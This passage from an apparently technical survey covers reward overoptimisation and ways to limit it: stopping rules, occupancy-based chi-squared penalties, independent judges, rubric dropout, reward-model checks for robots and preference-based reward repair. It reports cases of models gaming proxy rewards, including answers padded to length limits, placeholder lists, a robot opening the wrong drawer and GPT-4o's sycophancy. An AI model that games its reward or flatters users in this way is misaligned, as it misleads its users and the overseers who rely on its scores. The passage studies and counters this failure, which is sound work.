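In the earlier example with three places, the true rewards were 1, 0.1 and 0 and the proxy rewards were 0.9, 0 and 1. The angle between them was about 70 degrees, which has a sine of 0.94. While the agent gives up the second place, the proxy rises at its full rate of 1 (in units of its size), which is above 0.94, so training continues. Along the edge from the first place to the third, the rate is only 0.09, so the rule stops the agent at the start of this edge. Its true reward there is 0.47, the highest on the path.

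Now suppose that only the third place has any true value. This reward is 55 degrees from the proxy, so it is also within the 70-degree limit. The agent would stop at the same point, with a true reward of 0.53, although further optimisation would raise it to 1. A designer who knows only the limit can't tell the two cases apart, and the rule protects against the worse one.

In the experiments, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases without the stopping rule. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule gives no protection if the real angle is larger than θ, and estimating the occupancy measure in a large environment takes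 a lot of computation.

### Penalising actions or their consequences

A penalty lets the agent keep training but reduces its reward more for some policy changes than for others. The usual KL penalty compares the action probabilities of the new and old policies in each state the agent visits. Over a long sequence of actions, small changes in these probabilities can add up to a large change in which states the agent reaches.

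Suppose a robot in the kitchen has a 1% chance at each step of going down to the cellar, which it can't leave, and training raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities is only 0.004 nats, but the chance that the robot is in the cellar after 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence is a tenth as large, and the same rise appears after 1,000 steps.

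Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty of this kind, at any weight, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their blood-glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

They propose penalising the change in the occupancy measure instead. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which increases much more when rare behaviour becomes common. If a policy always gives an answer that used to appear once in 1,000 times, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 999. The difference is even greater for the policy described earlier, which exploits heavy-tailed errors. Once in 100,000 times, it gives an answer that used to appear once in 10¹⁸ times. Its KL divergence is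 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

The agent maximises

average proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σₚ · √(1 − r²),

where σₚ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward there. A more accurate proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a neural-network policy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell the new policy's actions from the base policy's and use its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true return over five runs for the best penalty weight they tried.

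| Environment | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Penalising occupancy worked better than penalising actions in all four environments. For blood glucose, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while penalising actions achieved none. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, perhaps because the best policies are too different from the base policy. A KL penalty on occupancy did slightly better there (−10.2, when it counted only the states visited), so chi-squared isn't always better.

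For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are the same. The chi-squared penalty raised the gold reward from 16.4 to 16.9, and the KL penalty raised it to 16.8. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

They picked the best penalty weights using the true reward, so the table shows what the penalties can achieve with ideal tuning.

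### The guarantee behind the chi-squared penalty

The penalty comes from a lower limit on the change in average true reward. With σ for the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and z for the rise in the average proxy in units of σₚ, the change is at least

(σ/r) · [z − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

In the three-answer example at λ = 0.03, σ is 0.156, r is 0.878, z is 0.972 and χ² is 0.988. The guaranteed gain is therefore (0.156/0.878) · (0.972 − 0.475), or 0.088, compared with an actual gain of 0.118.

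The base policy itself has a guaranteed gain of zero, so an agent that maximises this limit perfectly can't do worse than it. The agent may not improve, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

The guarantee is also looser than it needs to be, because the penalty covers all movement away from the base policy, including movement that only raises the proxy. Liu and colleagues remove that part of the penalty. They assume the true reward could be any function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy, find the worst such function for each policy, and choose the policy that scores highest under its own worst function. This amounts to maximising the worst-case limit from the last section, whose penalty term uses χ² − z² instead of χ².

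The table applies each method to the three-answer example. The first guarantee is from Laidlaw and colleagues and the second from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | A | B | C | First guarantee | Second guarantee | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 91.8% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.088 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.091 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Worst-case objective | 95.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

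The gain under a KL penalty is at most 0.119 here, because tilting raises the probability of C exponentially with its score. The chi-squared methods keep the probability of C lower while still getting rid of B. They need an estimate of r, but the chi-squared penalty tolerates a fairly large error in this example. A designer who estimated r as 0.99 would get C 7.9% of the time and a gain of 0.118.

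Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues. For each environment, they tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which can be calculated without the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. Their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the chi-squared penalty, and competitive true returns. The improvement in worst-case return is less impressive because their method optimises it directly.

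A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time, which rules out many implausible worst cases. It did best when the assumption held and lost its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. The designer can also see from the worst-case weights which feature a policy is most likely to sacrifice.

Neither guarantee covers behaviour that the base policy never produces. In theory the penalty for such behaviour is infinite, but in practice it depends on the classifier. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original chi-squared method still visited some states that the base policy never reaches, because the classifier had too little training to detect them. Training the classifier for longer greatly reduced the problem.

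### What a gold model can't show about people

Most of the evidence on language models in this section treats a gold model's scores as correct. An example from Gao and colleagues shows the limits of this. They gave their model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to choose among its answers.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
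|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The fall in gold score from the sponge to the tornado is overoptimisation as the experiment measures it. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the answer to the riddle. By the gold score, choosing from 30,000 answers worked better than choosing from 10, but most people would surely disagree.

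An agent can also exploit a gold model. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward for their chatbot. They left out the comparison with training on that reward because they found that enough optimisation would hack it.

Adding random noise to a gold model's labels also doesn't reproduce the systematic mistakes that people can make. The random mistakes in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues average out with more data. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study made systematic mistakes, and approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. Scores from a gold model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would have risen steadily, although accuracy barely improved.

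Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what people label and what they want. Performance on the intended objective can therefore peak before the gold model's score does, so a developer who trains until the gold score peaks may already have optimised too far. They also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

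## Noticing the gap during training and repairing the reward

The stopping rules and penalties in the last section require an estimate of how wrong the proxy is, and developers rarely have a good one. They can still look for problems while the agent trains by monitoring the score from a judge not used in training, the policy's distance from its starting point, disagreement among several reward networks, and samples of the agent's behaviour.

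How far the policy has moved is the easiest signal to measure but the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence adds up every change in the policy regardless of its direction. A language model can adopt a flattering tone with only a small increase in KL, while harmless changes in wording may produce a large one.

Reward networks trained on different samples of the data tend to give similar scores to familiar behaviour and different scores to unfamiliar behaviour, so growing disagreement between them suggests that the agent has moved beyond what the comparisons covered. But measuring disagreement can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

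Reading samples can reveal failures that a summary score doesn't show. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written proxy reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose steadily, but accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The responses had grown until they reached the 256-token limit, which cut off the line containing the answer. Only 10.9% of responses still had a properly formatted answer, down from 90.0%, so anyone who read a handful would have noticed the problem.

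Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward, which used the correct answers to score each response 1 if it was right, −1 if it was wrong and 0 if it gave no answer. This reward stayed flat throughout training because right and wrong answers both became rare. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% were wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.04.

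### An independent judge on medical questions

Developers often train language models with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A second language model checks an answer against every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 prompts from a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to use at every training step.

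The training judge's and independent judge's scores both rose at first. The independent judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the independent judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The independent judge is also a language model and can make mistakes. If it were only stricter, its score would be lower throughout, but the two scores would still rise and fall together. Errors that changed along with the answers could make the scores diverge, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer ran to the length limit. The training judge also erred almost entirely on the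 lenient side. It often marked criteria as met that the independent judge found unmet, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria.

### Dropping criteria at random

Many rubrics share generic criteria, such as good organisation. A model that learns to open with a bulleted summary can meet this criterion on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. To counter this, Yang and colleagues use rubric dropout, which leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because the training algorithm compares those answers with each other.

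Suppose one answer beats its rivals on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats them on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With the full rubric, both lead by 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 on average, but the first answer has no lead in half of the steps, and the second has none in one step in 16. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from answers that rely on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

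The table gives the independent judge's scores in per cent.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout had little effect on the peak and mainly slowed the decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who can use the independent judge would do better to stop at the peak, since the peak score is higher than the later scores in every row. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell where the peak is. Each row comes from one run per subject, so the differences of one or two points in medicine may be due to chance. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a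 slightly lower late score than dropping none.

Dropout works less well when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each one independently half the time removes the requirement completely in only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which further improved scores late in training in both subjects and at every model size they tested.

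### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A falling independent score is a clear warning, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, describe a failure in which the success rate rises. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several and trained it with Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. They measured what the robot had done from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer couldn't see. They then ran the trained policies on a real robot without further training.

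| Reward used for training | Simulation, success | Simulation, wrong drawer | Real robot, success | Real robot, wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In simulation, training with the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs that failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points. Training on the completion signal raised only the success rate, so the two don't have to rise together on this task. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, caused the same problem.

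Robometer had looked accurate before training. In pairs of one successful and one failed run from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85.0% of the time. When the robot in the failed run had opened the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 53.9%, little better than chance. These runs made up only about 17% of the failures. In most of the other failures the robot made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above this remaining group about 91% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

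KL divergence didn't reveal the problem either. Policies trained with Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards that caused no such failures.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential tilting described earlier. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so wrong-drawer runs can become more common even though Robometer scores them below successes on average. As a rough illustration, suppose every outcome always received its average score. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.5, successes would then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, both replacing runs that achieved little.

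A developer can use the same rule as a check before training. The outcomes of a few hundred runs by the starting policy are labeled, the reward model scores them, and the developer compares the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues tried this on a task where a robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube beside it. The check flagged one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of runs that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% during training, while in the other two it fell to zero. The check was right every time across nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

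The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label. The developer also has to know which runs an outcome can replace. In the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the right cube. The researchers therefore compared the averages for those two outcomes instead of using the average for all runs.

The last row of the table shows a repair. After each run, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again, and passes them to the same reward model. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing, and its average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful runs often nudged other drawers. Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, but the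 resulting policies also did better on the real robot.

### A chatbot update that passed its checks

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

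The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a poor check on this particular reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new signal used. If people give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were more independent and came closest to noticing the problem.

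This case shows that a model can pass all these checks and still behave badly. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. To find out, the company would have to train versions of the update with one change removed at a time, which it doesn't report doing. It also doesn't say whether it trained a reward network on the ratings or used them in some other way. The case fits the evidence that users sometimes reward agreement, but doesn't show how often they do.

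OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch. It also describes using AI judges to search for past conversations in which users became more upset, which may point to a problem that no user reported.

### Where the goblins came from

A later case had smaller consequences, but its cause is better documented. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) calls this reward a reward model, while OpenAI calls it a reward signal. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

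OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the personality reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Because this comparison holds the task fixed, it is stronger evidence than OpenAI had about GPT-4o.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's outputs as examples for later training. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove what a model has learned from it. OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so it had to add an instruction to its coding assistant to suppress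 them.

### Fresh comparisons and cautious scores

When a developer notices a gap, the most direct repair is to collect comparisons of the agent's current behaviour and retrain the reward network. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents, for example, found lasting loopholes only after feedback stopped. For language models, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly refreshing the reward model reduced overoptimisation, but only with certain ways of updating the model and carrying over the old data.

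Fresh comparisons can also come from too narrow a range of behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a method that repairs a proxy reward by comparing the agent's own runs with each other. In the tomato-watering task described earlier, the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler. The agent headed for the sprinkler in every run, and in the better runs it watered a few more tomatoes on the way. The method learned to reward the squares on this route even more highly, so the agent kept following it and never explored the tomatoes on the other side of the grid.

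Using several reward networks can provide some protection between rounds of feedback. A developer can use their average score, as in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, or a pessimistic score such as the lowest output or the average minus the standard deviation. Suppose five networks score a good answer 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, and an unfamiliar bad one 0.30, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. The bad answer has the higher average, 0.64 against 0.62. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 0.40 for the bad answer and 0.61 for the good one, so the good answer now scores higher. The subtraction would also penalise an unfamiliar good answer.

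Wang and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues substantially reduced overoptimisation with such ensembles, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. However, *Helping or Herding?*, a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite, concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks from scratch on comparisons from the tomato task. After about 1,800 comparisons, the ensemble rewarded an agent for every step on a tomato's square, although the true reward counts only the first visit. An agent trained on this reward stayed on one square. In the comparisons, visiting more tomato squares had always been better, which could lead all five networks to the same mistake.

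### Correcting a written reward

The same paper proposes *preference-based reward repair*, which starts from a reward that somebody has written by hand. Such a reward often gives sensible values in most situations and far too high a value in a few. The method keeps the written reward and trains a network g to output a correction for each move:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

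It also needs a *reference policy*, some other way of doing the task, which can be quite poor. The correction starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the repaired reward as it stands.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy, and have a person compare each run of one with each run of the other.
3. Fit the correction again, using all the comparisons so far.

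The loss in step 3 has three parts. Write g(τ) for the discounted sum of the corrections over a run τ. Then

loss = L + c₁ · (average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the written reward ranked correctly) + c₂ · (average of g(τ)² for the preferred run, over pairs that it ranked wrongly).

L is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed with the repaired reward. The second term penalizes any correction to runs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The third term applies to pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly, and penalizes raising the reward of the better run. It does not penalize lowering the reward of the worse run, so most of the correction is made to the worse run.

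In the kitchen example, suppose the written reward gives 1 for the cupboard, 0.9 for the dishwasher and 0.5 for the counter, and the reference policy always uses the counter. The first robot goes to the cupboard, and a person says that the counter is better. The plain Bradley-Terry loss would typically move the values of the cupboard and the counter by the same amount. If each moves by 0.5, the counter rises to 1 and the cupboard falls to 0.5, so the next robot uses the counter, as the reference policy does. If the whole correction is applied to the cupboard, its value falls to 0 and the counter stays at 0.5, so the next robot chooses the dishwasher, which is the best option.

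Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that one comparison can be enough in cases like this, whereas comparing random pairs of n options takes n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 if there are 100 places to put a mug. The advantage depends on the written reward scoring the dishwasher correctly. If it had scored the dishwasher below the counter, the next robot would have used the counter.

The weights c₁ and c₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the written reward ranked correctly, so they shrink as comparisons accumulate. They are 0.1 with 100 such pairs and 0.01 with 1,000, so the comparisons can eventually raise a reward that was too low.

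The paper also proves that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy, though this guarantee means little if the reference policy is bad. It holds because people have by then compared the policy's runs with the reference runs, and the repaired reward agrees with their answers while still favoring the policy. The proof assumes perfect training, error-free answers that reflect how much return each run's actions lost, and comparisons that cover everything either policy might do.

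### What the repair achieved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and a harder layout of the tomato task. A program generated noisy comparisons from the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of runs, since 79 runs from each policy give 79 × 79 pairs.

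After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better policies than any alternative in three tasks. In the fourth, traffic, they matched a reward network learned from scratch. The alternatives included the occupancy penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, tuned using the true reward. Those penalties keep an agent near the reference policy, which limits its performance when that policy is poor. The repaired policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

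The first results came from only three runs per method and could have been due to chance, so the researchers added six more. Repair then did significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no alternative did significantly better than repair once feedback had begun. Repairing the reward with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without the extra terms, led to worse and less stable performance in all four tasks, which supports the reasoning for adding them.

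Results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised network. The written reward mattered more. The method still worked with written rewards that undervalued some good behaviour, although it needed more comparisons in the tomato task. It failed to reach good performance in that task when they replaced the written reward with random values. Performance in the tomato task also fell when they doubled the noise in the answers. Doubling the noise means, for example, that the program labels a pair correctly 75% of the time instead of 90%.

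Nobody has shown that people could give this feedback. A full run in the glucose simulator has 5,760 steps. The researchers cut it into thirds, but an annotator would still have to judge 1,920 steps at a time. People might also make systematic mistakes that the simulated noise doesn't include.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also applied the relearning test to the repaired rewards. New policies trained for the same number of steps as in the repair came close to the best achievable return in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. Longer training did not worsen the results in the traffic task and improved them in the pandemic task, but substantially longer training made the glucose policies worse.

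This is likely because the comparisons covered only behaviour that a policy reaches within the original number of steps. The researchers advise anyone who reuses a repaired reward to train for the same number of steps as in the repair. Training for longer would require new comparisons on policies trained for that long.
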